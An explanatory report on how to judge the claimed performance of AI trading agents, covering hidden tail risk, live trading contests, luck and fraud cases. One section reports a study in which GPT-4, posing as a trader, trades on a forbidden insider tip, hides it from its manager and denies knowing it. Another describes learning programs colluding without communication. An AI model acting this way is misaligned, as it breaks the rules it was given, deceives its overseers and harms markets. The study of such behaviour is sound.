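- **Delayed bonuses.** The manager waits until the fund closes. But the fund's growth in good years exactly offsets the chance of a collapse, so waiting doesn't remove the expected reward. In an example with a $100 million fund and a ten-year wait, Foster and Young give $43.3 million as the expected bonus. That is really the bonus if the fund survives, and multiplying it by the 38.6% chance of survival gives about $17 million.
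- **An equity stake.** The manager has to keep some of their own money in the fund. They can cancel out this exposure with trades elsewhere, and even if they can't, a fair bet doesn't reduce the expected value of their stake.
- **Penalties.** The manager deposits money and forfeits it if the fund fails. This works best in theory, but a penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers also keeps out skilled ones.

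A penalty large enough to deter unskilled managers can also deter skilled ones. Suppose a manager must deposit $1 and promises to double the benchmark's return. A skilled manager could double that $1 privately, so the job is worthwhile only if it pays more than $1. An unskilled manager who imitates the record has a 50% chance of earning the fee and a 50% chance of losing the $1, so the same threshold applies. The argument assumes managers care only about their expected wealth. Those who strongly dislike risk might stay away, although Foster and Young point out they could spread the risk by running several funds with independent bets.

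The later published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using their returns alone. Investors also need to see the managers' positions and strategies. A training reward calculated only from returns has the same limitation.

### A test that allows for unseen losses

Ordinary significance tests can give badly wrong results on such records. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) constructs a fund that held the S&P 500 and placed an extra bet every six months. Each bet either raised the fund's value by 2% or, with a probability of about 2%, bankrupted it. The strategy required no skill, but the fund's alpha had a t-statistic of 17.05, compared with 3.92 for Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company.

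Their alternative test allows for losses that haven't happened yet:

1. Subtract the Treasury-bill return and the effect of market exposure from each period's return.
2. Compound what remains to find how many times $1 would have grown. Call the result C.
3. Use 1/C as the p-value.

This works because of Markov's inequality. If an account can't fall below zero and has an expected final value of $1, its chance of reaching $C or more is at most 1/C. A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires the account to end up worth twenty times what the same money would be worth in the market. The artificial fund has a p-value of 0.14 and Berkshire has one of 0.013. For the system that buys 90-cent contracts, five perfect years give a p-value of 0.59, which is its chance of surviving that long by luck. It would need 29 perfect years to get below 0.05.

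Skilled traders also have difficulty passing the test. Someone who earned a steady alpha of 5% a year would need about 61 years to pass. Foster and colleagues reduce this problem by calculating how the asset would have grown with borrowed money, after paying for options that protect against a total loss. This lowers Berkshire's p-value to 0.00095. But such options are sold only for well-known stocks, not for a private account with secret positions. Foster and colleagues also warn that if Berkshire is the best of 500 stocks, correcting for that selection raises the p-value to 0.475.

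### Manipulation-proof measures

Traders can also raise their Sharpe ratio without any skill. After a lucky start, for example, they can reduce their exposure so that later returns don't dilute the good ones. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that this kind of gaming substantially affects popular measures even when trading costs are high. They derived a measure that, under certain conditions, a trader can't expect to improve by trading without useful information:

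Θ = 1 / ((1 − ρ) × Δt) × ln[average of ((1 + r) / (1 + r_f))^(1 − ρ)]

Here r is the account's return in each period, r_f is the Treasury-bill return, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ sets how heavily losses count. The result is the steady yearly return above Treasury bills that an investor who weighs losses this way would find as attractive as the actual record.

Suppose a fair bet has a 10% chance each year of halving an account and otherwise gains 5.6%, and Treasury bills pay nothing. Over ten years with one loss, the average return and the Sharpe ratio are both zero. The manipulation-proof score, with its risk-aversion parameter ρ set to 3, is −9.4% because it weights the large loss more heavily than the small gains. Maillard (2017) also found in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* that the measure penalises tail risk.

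But the measure uses only returns that have occurred. If the loss hasn't happened, the same account scores +5.4%. The system that buys 90-cent contracts scores 10.5% a year while it survives, whatever the value of ρ. A single total loss would make its score infinitely bad for any ρ above 1, so its expected score is terrible, but 59% of its five-year records would still look excellent. The measure removes the incentive to game the score when every possible outcome counts, but it can't reveal a hidden risk from a single record in which the loss hasn't happened.

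### Collusion without communication

Profits can also come from weaker competition between traders. In a hypothetical example, two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each lot (a fixed number of units) that either buys raises the price by $1 for both.

| Lots bought | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 and 3 | $20 | $15 |
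| 4 and 4 | $16 | $16 |

Both earn more if each buys three lots, but either could gain by buying a fourth. Competition should therefore lead each to buy four, which also brings the price closer to the asset's true value.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a richer version of this market. It has a few informed traders, noise traders who buy and sell at random, investors who respond to the price but not to information, and a market maker who sets the price. The informed traders are reinforcement-learning programs. Each keeps a running estimate of how profitable every order size is in each situation, usually chooses the size with the highest estimate and sometimes experiments. The programs can't send each other messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate, but they learn to earn more than they would under competition.

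Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms. In the first, the programs learn a punishment strategy. If the price moves further than restrained trading would explain, they trade aggressively for a while, which makes it unprofitable to exceed the restrained amount. This works only when there is little noise trading and prices don't already reflect most of the traders' information. Heavy noise trading would make a rival's large order indistinguishable from a random one.

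The second mechanism comes from a flaw in how the programs learn, and it can work when noise is high or prices are efficient. When a large order loses money by bad luck, the program lowers its estimate for that order size and stops choosing it, so an estimate that is too low never gets corrected. An estimate that is too high does get corrected, because the program keeps placing that order and updating on the results. Large orders are more exposed to this bad luck, so all the programs drift towards small ones. As long as they share this bias, they keep their orders small without any threat of punishment.

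It's unclear how far this carries over to real markets. The programs learn over very many rounds in a market whose rules stay fixed, while real markets change and new traders can enter and take the profits. Firms also use different algorithms and rarely let an untrained program experiment with real money. LLM trading agents don't keep tables of estimated profits, so the second mechanism may not apply to them in this form. But many agents run on the same few language models, which could give them similar biases. The simulation is good evidence that collusion doesn't require communication, but it doesn't show that AI traders collude on any actual exchange.

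### Insider trading in a simulated firm

A system can also break a rule that it was told to follow. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested this in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, with GPT-4 acting as a stock trader at an invented firm. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed better results, but GPT-4 couldn't find good trades. Then a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management didn't allow trading on such information.

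In most runs, GPT-4 bought the stock anyway. In its report to the manager, it usually hid the tip and gave another reason for the trade, such as market trends. When the manager asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it often said it had not. Explicitly forbidding insider trading made the behaviour less common but didn't eliminate it.

The researchers built this scenario to provoke the behaviour, so its frequency in the study is weak evidence of how often an agent would do this in ordinary use. The model may also have treated the exchange as fiction. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its results can't be used to estimate how current models would behave. The study still illustrates how a profit score fails. The illegal trade would have raised the score, and the agent's own explanation would have misled anyone who relied on it.

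### Evidence that would expose each fault

Faults in an agent's data can be just as hard to see. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that small corruptions of the input data can ruin an agent that looked sound. In their one-month backtest, which did not include trading costs, one agent lost 61% after its data was corrupted, while another earned more than before by taking larger risks.

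| Fault | What the returns show | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare large loss | Steady gains until the loss happens | A full list of positions and a stress test |
| Collusion | Higher profits | Orders from all the traders and controlled experiments |
| Insider trading | A good trade | A log of everything the agent received before the order |
| Corrupted account data | Higher or lower profits | A comparison of the agent's data with the broker's records |

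A stress test calculates what the current positions would lose in a specified event. For the system that buys 90-cent contracts, it would show on the first day that a 100% loss was possible. The test has to consider events that affect several positions at once. If the system spread its money over 20 unrelated contracts a year, about two would lose, so it would probably not keep its perfect record, but it would also be in little danger of losing everything. If all 20 depended on the same election, it would still have a 10% chance of losing everything.

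Foster and Young note that a manager can place the risky bet for a single day and hold the benchmark portfolio for the rest of the reporting period, so a list of month-end holdings would look harmless. A complete trade log would show the bet. A developer can also limit the risk in advance by banning options and borrowing, as some of the stock-trading benchmarks effectively do, although a few large stock positions can still cause heavy losses.

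To detect insider trading, software outside the agent's control has to record the agent's messages, because an agent that hides a tip from its manager could also leave it out of its own notes. Even with a complete log, someone has to judge whether the information was public.

Collusion is the hardest of these faults to detect because each program's log contains only ordinary orders and the profit estimates behind them. In a simulator, a tester can force one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. If the others respond with larger orders and later scale them back, they have probably learned to punish aggressive trading. If they don't respond, the tester can retrain one program with a different learning method and see whether the high profits disappear. Regulators can't rerun a real market this way, and a firm usually sees only its own orders.

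## Tests in live markets

In a live test, a model trades before the outcomes occur, so neither its training data nor its search results can contain them. If it trades with real money, its orders also fill at actual exchange prices, which removes most of the errors a simulator can make.

All the agents in a live test trade through the same few weeks, and nobody can rerun those weeks to see how much of the result was luck. A model released a month later can't be tested live on the same days. In paper trading, software still has to estimate what each trade would have cost.

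The table shows how many accounts in five live tests ended with a profit. The remaining accounts did no better than an account that never traded would have done.

| Test | Length | Money | Accounts in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season (October 2025) | 17 days | Real | 2 of 6 |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 (November 2025) | 2 weeks | Real | 6 of 32 |
| DX Terminal Pro (February 2026) | 21 days | Real, from users | 16% of about 3,500 |
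| University of Hong Kong (April 2026) | 6 weeks | Not stated | At least 3 of 10 |
| DXAP (August 2026) | 1 week | Mostly simulated | 15% of 117 |

### Alpha Arena

Nof1, an AI company, started the first season of Alpha Arena on 18 October 2025. Six models each had $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid, a public exchange. These contracts follow a coin's price and let traders bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models made a decision every two to three minutes. They all received the same instructions, along with prices, volumes and technical indicators, but no news.

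ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances:

| Account | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| No trading | $10,000 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The reports don't match exactly. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%.

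Borrowing magnified both gains and losses. On 19 October, Claude bought about $67,000 of bitcoin with an account worth $10,259. Bitcoin rose 2.8% by the next day, and the trade closed automatically with a profit of about $1,800. Shortly before the trade closed, the whole account was up 23%, but two weeks later it had lost 42%.

Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it) to see how well an entrant could do by luck. About 10% of the random accounts did as well as the best model had done by the middle of the season. Alpha Arena had six entrants. If all six had traded randomly and independently, the chance that at least one would have done that well is about 47%, so the best model's mid-season result is weak evidence of skill. By the end of the season the best model had given up most of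 its gains, and Ross concluded that none of the six had done better than random trading.

Nof1 warns that early successes may be luck and that one run can't establish which model trades best. The winner, Qwen3 Max, was not set to its highest level of reasoning, while the other five models were. A single 17-day contest isn't good evidence that less reasoning improves trading.

Season 1.5 began on 19 November 2025, according to Struct, a site that tracks betting markets. Eight models traded US technology stocks in four contests, with $10,000 per model in each, according to a Bloomberg report that ThinkAdvisor republished in 2026. In one contest the models received a variety of signals, in another they had instructions to trade defensively, in a third they could see how their rivals were doing, and in the last they could use high leverage.

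The 32 accounts together lost about a third of their money. The Bloomberg report doesn't give an index return for the same two weeks, so readers can't tell how much of the loss came from falling stocks. ForkLog reported that Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four contests.

One model had four of the six profitable accounts among the 32. If the profitable accounts had been scattered at random, some model would have had four of them only about once in 300 times. This is the best sign of skill in either season, but the four contests weren't independent. The model traded the same kind of stocks over the same two weeks in each, so one lucky view of the market could have made money in all four.

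### Live prices with simulated money

Paper trading is much cheaper than real trading, so researchers can test more models. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models for 50 days on 15 US stocks and ten Polymarket questions. The models received current prices and news and set the share of their money to put into each asset. They could not borrow or sell short.

LiveTradeBench's equations leave out trading costs. This is a small error for an agent that rarely trades Apple shares, but it matters more on Polymarket, where all the models in *ForecastGym* lost money after trading costs.

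*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. The agents received only their holdings, current prices and a set of tools, and had to find any other information themselves. Most had poor returns and controlled risk badly, and they beat the market more easily in the US than in China. The paper describes the test as live but also mentions filters that keep out later information, which a test run only in real time wouldn't need.

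The University of Hong Kong's test began in April 2026. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes ten models that each started with $100,000 and traded mainly foreign currencies, though they could also trade a stock index and precious metals. It says the models were connected to live market data but doesn't say whether the money was real. Currencies have no equivalent of an index fund, so the simplest benchmark is cash, which would have earned a fraction of a percent over the six weeks.

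Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9% and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1%. Kimi and Seed also made money, while GPT and GLM roughly broke even. The press release calls Qwen the most profitable model in one passage but says in another that Kimi had the strongest return. The second claim may refer to risk-adjusted return, though the release doesn't say so.

All three research groups conclude that models with high scores on general AI tests aren't necessarily good traders. That may be true, but the live-market tests would probably have led to the same conclusion even if it were false. When returns over a few weeks are mostly luck, they correlate only weakly with anything else, including trading skill.

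### Agents that trade for users

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these tests with real money, DX Terminal Pro, which the company DX Research Group ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Users deposited ether, a cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts. Agents running on a single Qwen model used it to trade 12 memecoins, which are coins people buy mostly to speculate. Users could write a strategy and adjust settings such as risk and trade size, but they couldn't pick individual trades. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it again at the same price lost about 4.5%.

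*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that the median account ended with 49% of its money, but users as a group withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. Larger accounts may have lost less, or a few winners' gains may have offset many others' losses. One would also need to know the return from holding the 12 coins to separate losses caused by bad decisions from those caused by falling prices.

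The same paper compares AI agents with human traders on Hyperliquid and finds that the agents won 41% of their trades while the humans won 50%. This comparison covers only the four days ending on 15 August 2026, although the paper spans six months. It also uses a different group of agents, called DXAP, most of which traded $10,000 of simulated money. Their simulator filled every order at the current price and left out the regular payments that holders of perpetual futures make to each other.

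The agents completed 353 trades in those four days and the humans 16,009. Trades on the same day aren't independent, and the researchers found that ignoring this made their intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. With that correction, the gap of nine percentage points is about 1.4 standard errors rather than 3.4, so luck could easily explain it.

The comparison may also have favoured the human traders, because the researchers took them from the exchange's leaderboard and included only accounts with between $1,000 and $100,000. This excluded anyone who had already lost nearly everything.

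### Win rates and profit

Even an accurate win rate says nothing about profit unless it comes with the size of the gains and losses:

average profit per trade = win rate × average gain − (1 − win rate) × average loss

A trader who wins 41% of the time breaks even if the average gain is 1.44 times the average loss. *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%*, published by ShiZhen AI, includes a snapshot of Alpha Arena from 23 October 2025. Qwen3 Max ranked first with a gain of 32%, although it had won only 31.8% of its 22 trades. The system in the previous section that buys 90-cent contracts wins 90% of the time but has an expected profit of zero.

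There is better evidence that the DXAP agents traded badly. They lost a total of $217,000 from 8 June to 26 July 2026, adjusted for changes in fees. Without any fees, they would still have lost $148,000.

### How often luck would change the leader

The best and worst of the ten models in the Hong Kong test finished 25 percentage points apart after six weeks. Luck alone could explain a gap that large. If the models were equally skilled and their returns followed a bell curve, the gap between the best and worst would average 3.08 standard deviations, which is 25 points if the standard deviation is 8.1 points.

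That is equivalent to annual volatility of about 24%. An account could reach it by holding a currency pair with 8% volatility at three times leverage. If the real accounts were less volatile, skill would have to explain more of the gap.

If ten models were equally skilled, the winner of one contest would win a repeat only one time in ten. Suppose instead that one model were better and earned an average of 2 points more than each rival every six weeks, or about 17 points a year. That would be an extraordinary advantage, but the model would still win only about 14% of six-week contests. A contest would have to last about four years for the better model to have an even chance of winning.

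A model can greatly improve its chance of coming first by taking more risk. If one of ten models without skill takes three times as much risk as the others, it comes first about 31% of the time, compared with 10% if all took equal risk. It also comes last just as often, but readers who hear only about the winner won't know that.

DX Research Group measured some of this luck by running identical copies of an agent template, whose results ended up about $3,500 apart. In another test, two runs of the same agent 15 minutes apart produced an $88 loss and a $21 gain. An agent's rank in one period had a correlation of just 0.02 with its rank in the next, so people would have gained nothing on average by moving their money to the previous winners.

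The model's own randomness also affects the results of live contests. The researchers recorded market situations and presented each one to several models three times, requiring them to trade each time. Claude Fable 5 changed its trade in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. The changes made no measurable difference to the average quality of the trades, which was no better than chance. But in a live contest a model acts on only one of those choices, and that choice can decide who wins.

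### How organisers affect the result

The date on which a season ends can affect the results as much as the models' trades do. On 27 October 2025, less than two weeks into Alpha Arena's first season, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. When the season ended a week later, their gains were 22% and 5% respectively. Nothing suggests that Nof1 chose the date to help a particular model, but an organiser who can decide when to stop can pick a time when the results look good.

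Season 1.5 illustrates the same problem, because trading continued after Nof1 had announced the winners. ForkLog reported that by 8 December Grok 4.20 was the only model still in profit. Struct lists a betting market on the season's winner with 199 traders and $31,000 in bets. The leaderboard at the end of the season was to settle those bets.

Publicizing winners creates a similar distortion across contests. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 arenas and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model made money in only two. When several models compete, at least one is likely to make money by luck, so almost any arena can advertise a profitable AI trader.

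Organisers also revise the prompts. Nof1 developed its instructions over many test runs and found that small changes in wording strongly affected how the models traded. Barton and colleagues went through 24 versions before DX Terminal Pro opened. In one revision, they moved the sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, and the share of the model's written reasoning that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

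Barton and colleagues kept the model and the prompt template fixed for all 21 days, so the results at least belong to one version of the system. Keeping conditions fixed is much harder across seasons of a competition. GPT-5 came last in Alpha Arena's first season and GPT-5.1 came second in the next, but Nof1 had also replaced cryptocurrencies with stocks and changed the rules. For season two, it planned to add web search, more data and more time for reasoning. If the models do better, the new tools may be the reason. Keeping one older model in each new season, with its old prompt, would help to separate the effect of a better model from the effect of changed conditions.

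An agent's design may matter more than the model it uses. In one live benchmark that combined four agent designs with several models, the design explained more of the variation in results than the choice of model did. A ranking that lists only model names omits the agent design.

Leaderboards can influence agents as well as people. DXAP's agents saw a short list that included the three coins with the largest gains. They bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two had similar market conditions. This is good evidence that being on the list caused the extra purchases. It doesn't show how users choose between ranked agents, because the researchers measured only which coins the agents bought.

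### The case for live tests

Supporters can accept most of these criticisms and still prefer live tests to backtests. Yu and colleagues argue that testing on current data prevents leaks, so no one has to detect and correct them afterwards. Outsiders also don't have to trust a vendor's cutoff date or the timestamps on old documents.

Nof1 adds that paper trading can't reproduce everything that happens in a real market. The person on the other side of an order may know something the trader doesn't, and may accept only the trades that are about to lose the trader money. A simulator that fills every order at the current price leaves out this risk. Hyperliquid also publishes its trades, so outsiders can check that they took place.

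Live tests can also show how agents behave long before they show whether the agents have skill. Across the 6,400 completed positions in DXAP's records, the median position used five times leverage whether the coin was calm or volatile, although volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile. The median position lost 0.1% in the least volatile group and 1.0% in the most volatile.

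The simulator closed 205 of those positions because losses had used up the money behind them. Of these, 128 came from agents that followed price trends and had the highest setting for trading frequency, a combination that accounted for only 11% of all positions. A simple rule that closes every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points (interval 0.21 to 0.57), though the agents would still not have made a profit. A developer could use these findings to make an agent safer without knowing whether it can beat the market.

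Narrower live tests can produce evidence faster. The investment firm Intelligent Alpha asks ten models to predict the direction of companies' earnings, which gives many more separate outcomes than one trading account does. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Judging that figure requires knowing how often always guessing the more common direction would be right.

The poor results so far may also understate what LLM agents can do. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, points out that the arenas give agents little access to private research and worse execution than a hedge fund would have. He expects the same agents to do better inside one. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, likewise says that LLMs can't make money without sophisticated software and data around them. Nof1 benefits if people believe this, because it sells a system for building trading agents, but the effect of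 the fee sentence shows how much the surrounding software matters.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue Management, wrote that none of the AI trading bots he follows has shown a lasting edge. He expects that when such strategies begin to work, the public won't hear about it for some time, because their owners will earn more by keeping them secret. Public arenas would then contain mostly agents that don't work.

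## Performance claims that outsiders cannot check

Traders with a working strategy and people selling one that doesn't exist both have good reason to keep the details secret. People who see only the advertised return usually can't tell whether there is a real strategy behind it.

### False, selected, unrecorded and vague claims

Suppose an advertisement states that an AI trading bot made 40% last year. Readers can't tell from the advertisement which of three problems the claim might have. It may be false, because the bot lost money or never traded. It may be true but selectively reported, because the seller ran 50 bots and mentions only this one. Or the result may be impossible to reconstruct, because nobody kept records of the trades or the seller won't release them. Reconstructing an LLM agent's result also requires the prompts and the exact version of the model, which the model's vendor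 may have since withdrawn.

Other claims are too vague for any result to contradict. One example is "Our AI finds opportunities before the market does," which specifies no return, dates or benchmark.

A claim can be vague even if it contains an exact number. Suppose a seller advertises "buy" signals that are 98% accurate, and counts a signal as accurate if the price rises by 0.2% at any point in the next seven days. A cryptocurrency with a daily volatility of 3% and no trend has about a 98% chance of rising that much, so randomly chosen signals would meet the claim. A trader who followed them and sold at each 0.2% gain would earn nothing on average, even before costs, because losses averaging nearly 10% in the other 2% of cases would cancel the gains.

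Bank and brokerage records can expose a false claim. They can't expose a selected one, because the records of the advertised bot are genuine.

### A perfect record for one person in 1,024

Suppose someone emails 1,024 people a prediction every week for ten weeks of whether the stock market will go up or down. Ten such predictions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences, so each person can receive a different one. Whatever the market does, exactly one person receives ten correct predictions, ten people receive nine, and 45 receive eight.

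The person who received ten correct predictions has what looks like strong evidence of skill. Every email arrived before the outcome, and someone guessing at random would get all ten right only about once in a thousand tries. Analyzing those ten emails cannot reveal the trick, because the wrong predictions went to 1,023 other people. The eleventh prediction still has only a 50% chance of being right.

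The sender can also stop emailing anyone who has received a wrong prediction, which cuts the number of emails from 10,240 to 2,046 and leaves fewer people who remember the mistakes.

A perfect record can also arise without any dishonesty. If 1,024 sellers each guess independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets ten out of ten. That seller may sincerely believe in the method and advertise an accurate record. A timestamp shows when someone made a prediction, but not how many other predictions they or their competitors made.

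### What 18 studies of LLM trading reported

Research papers contain far more detail than advertisements, but often not enough for a reader to reproduce the result. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers from 2022 to 2026: 13 trading systems, one benchmark, two market simulators and two proposed software frameworks. They assessed each paper against six threats to its conclusions. The threat did not apply in 20 of the 108 assessments, all for the simulators and frameworks.

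| Threat | What an adequate paper had to report | Papers assessed | Adequate | Partial | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When each kind of input became available, and the order of steps from signal to trade | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Model memory | The model version and a training cutoff before the test, or an equivalent control, for every model and period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Stock or coin list | How and when the researchers chose it and what happened to assets that left, or a list fixed before the test period | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
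| Costs | The size of the commission and of at least one other trading cost | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Selection and reruns | Separate data for choosing and testing, or a correction, plus the spread of at least three full runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Market periods | Separate results for at least two defined periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

For the last row, the review's table lists six adequate papers, but its text names only four and rates the other two, FinCon and TiMi, as partial. The text convincingly explains that FinCon defined only one period of high volatility and that TiMi's four cases differed by the assets traded rather than by period. At most 6 of the 88 applicable assessments were adequate.

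The zeros in the table are partly due to a strict standard, which all of a paper's relevant experiments had to meet. A paper that fully documented two models but omitted the training cutoff of a third would not pass. The last column is more informative because it covers papers that didn't address the threat at all.

Most papers reported something about repeated runs or statistical significance. But none of them corrected its results for the number of strategies tried, and repeating a run doesn't correct for that. FinMem's developers, for example, repeated their test five times, but they had chosen the system's risk setting based on its return in the test period.

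Readers can't correct for the selection of the best result from a table of average returns, because the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting both require a record of the trials. The number of trials to count also depends on how the developer chose the published result. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 configurations, and running each five times produces 60 results. A developer who picks the configuration with the best average has chosen among 12 candidates, while one who publishes the best single run has chosen from a larger set.

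Some published error margins are also hard to interpret. FinBen, a benchmark of LLMs on financial tasks, reported a return of 28.19% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.51 for GPT-4, with 95% confidence intervals. Xu and colleagues could not determine whether those intervals reflect differences between stocks, between repeated runs, or both. Neither kind of difference would show how much the return might vary in another market period.

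The tests were also short. Of ten papers that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test of 365 days or more.

This doesn't prove that the reported returns were wrong. A team that carefully removed late news but didn't describe how gets the same rating as a team that never considered the problem. Xu and colleagues didn't rerun any of the systems, and they ignored later revisions and other people's reproductions of the results.

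They also picked the 18 papers by hand to cover different designs, so the review can't show how common these gaps are in the whole field. They refined the criteria while reading instead of fixing them in advance. Some of the review's references are careless. For example, its sources for the claim that researchers have long criticised backtests include a paper on encrypted medical diagnosis.

Yao and Zheng's audit gives the finding on costs some support, since about half of the studies it covered also gave no information on costs or turnover. The two samples probably share some papers, so the audit is not a fully independent confirmation.

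### Trading bots that allegedly did not exist

The most detailed public evidence about commercial products often comes from lawsuits, because a regulator can obtain bank records and program code that customers never see. The table lists four US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) cases against sellers of supposed trading bots or signals. The last column contains the SEC's allegations, not court findings.

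| Case | What the seller advertised | Money involved | What the SEC alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptoaiml, September 2026 | AI trading signals with 98% accuracy | More than $12.5 million | No trading took place |
| TSAI Pro, September 2026 | AI bots for rent, with guaranteed profits | More than $2.8 million | The bots did not exist |
| Nathan Fuller, May 2026 | AI bots that exploited price gaps between crypto exchanges | About $12.3 million | The code had no AI, and about 3% of the money bought crypto |
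| 5 Fruits Enterprises, September 2025 | Bots that traded options | $4.7 million | The company had no automated trading |

The SEC (2026) alleges that Cryptoaiml's operators posed as investment professionals in WhatsApp groups, shared supposed AI signals and sent people to a fake trading platform that displayed invented profits. Customers who tried to withdraw money allegedly found their accounts frozen until they paid a fee.

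The 98% figure comes from two legal summaries of the complaint, Ballard Spahr's *SEC Charges WhatsApp-Driven Crypto Fraud Schemes Totaling Over $15 Million* (2026) and Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026), and does not appear in the SEC's press release. Neither summary explains what counted as an accurate signal, so the claim was vague as well as allegedly false.

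Ballard Spahr also reports that TSAI's most expensive bot cost $500,000 and came with a promise of $17,500 a day for 360 days. That adds up to $6.3 million, or 12.6 times the price.

The SEC alleges that Fuller promised some investors returns of more than 40% to 50% within 30 to 45 days. Even 40% every 45 days would turn $10,000 into about $150,000 in a year. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2026), Fuller claimed that his bots limited losses to 3%, but their code contained no such limit. He allegedly spent about $380,000 of investors' money on crypto without using any bots, and made no profit on it.

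The complaint also describes faked evidence, including an account statement that showed one investor a profit of more than 334% between October 2023 and March 2024. When investors had trouble withdrawing their money, Fuller allegedly invented an audit company and used ChatGPT to write a letter from it. Even a successful withdrawal would not have exposed the scheme, because he allegedly paid out about $5.5 million in Ponzi-like payments, which pass off investors' own deposits as profits.

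Bloomberg Government's *Vegas Firm's Options Trading Bots Didn't Really Exist, SEC Says* (2025) describes similar allegations against 5 Fruits Enterprises, which raised money from more than 140 investors. In an older case, Brian Sewell taught an online crypto course and told students his hedge fund would use AI. The SEC (2024) alleged that the scheme cost 15 students $1.2 million, and Sewell and his company agreed to settle.

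The largest example comes from the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Mirror Trading International promised at least 10% a month from a trading bot, and its founder took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people. According to the CFTC (2024), he created fake customer balances with demo accounts on MetaTrader, a widely used trading program. The screens would have looked like a real account. A US court entered a default judgment against him in 2023, meaning he lost without contesting the case.

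Official filings can be just as misleading. Cryptoaiml and TSAI both pointed customers to a Form D, a notice that companies send to the SEC when they sell certain unregistered investments. The SEC does not approve the form's contents, and it alleges that both filings were false. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) announced charges against 38 entities for allegedly posing as investment advisers by filing false registration forms and failing to supply records to support what they had filed.

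The SEC won default judgments in two earlier cases about such forms, against AI Investment Education Foundation in April 2026 and AI Financial Education Foundation in June. Both cases concerned statements in the forms, not trading results. AI Investment Education Foundation is also a defendant in a suit in which the SEC (2025) alleges that supposed crypto platforms and investment clubs took at least $14 million from retail investors.

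These cases show that a dashboard, a statement or a registration form is weak evidence when the seller produced it. The cases include only sellers that regulators pursued, so they don't show what share of trading bots are fraudulent.

### Real firms that overstated their AI

Firms that really manage money can also exaggerate their use of AI. In March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. It found that Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system for predicting successful companies, although it had not developed that ability, and that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The firms paid a combined $400,000 in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

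These cases concerned what the technology did, and knowing that tells a customer little about returns. A firm can overstate its AI but report its profits correctly, or run a sophisticated LLM agent but advertise the best of 100 backtests. Confirming that the AI exists therefore does not verify the advertised performance.

### Rules on advertised returns

The main US rule on advisers' advertisements is in the SEC's *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), and firms have had to comply with it since November 2022. It bars advisers from stating a material fact unless they reasonably believe they could support the statement if the SEC asked. The SEC can therefore check the evidence, but ordinary customers have no right to do so.

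An adviser who advertises returns before fees must show returns after fees just as prominently. Unless the portfolio is a private fund, the advertisement must also show returns for the last one, five and ten years, or for the portfolio's whole life if that is shorter. These fixed periods make it harder to advertise only a lucky stretch.

The rule sets separate conditions for hypothetical performance, which includes backtests and any other results that no actual portfolio of the adviser achieved. The adviser needs a policy to ensure that the results are relevant to the intended audience, and must explain the assumptions, risks and limitations. But the requirement to show results for one, five and ten years does not apply, so an adviser can choose the dates of a backtest more freely than those of a real record. The presentation must still be fair and balanced. Showing the best of 100 backtests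 without disclosing how many were run would probably mislead readers, but the rule doesn't set a standard way to correct for that number.

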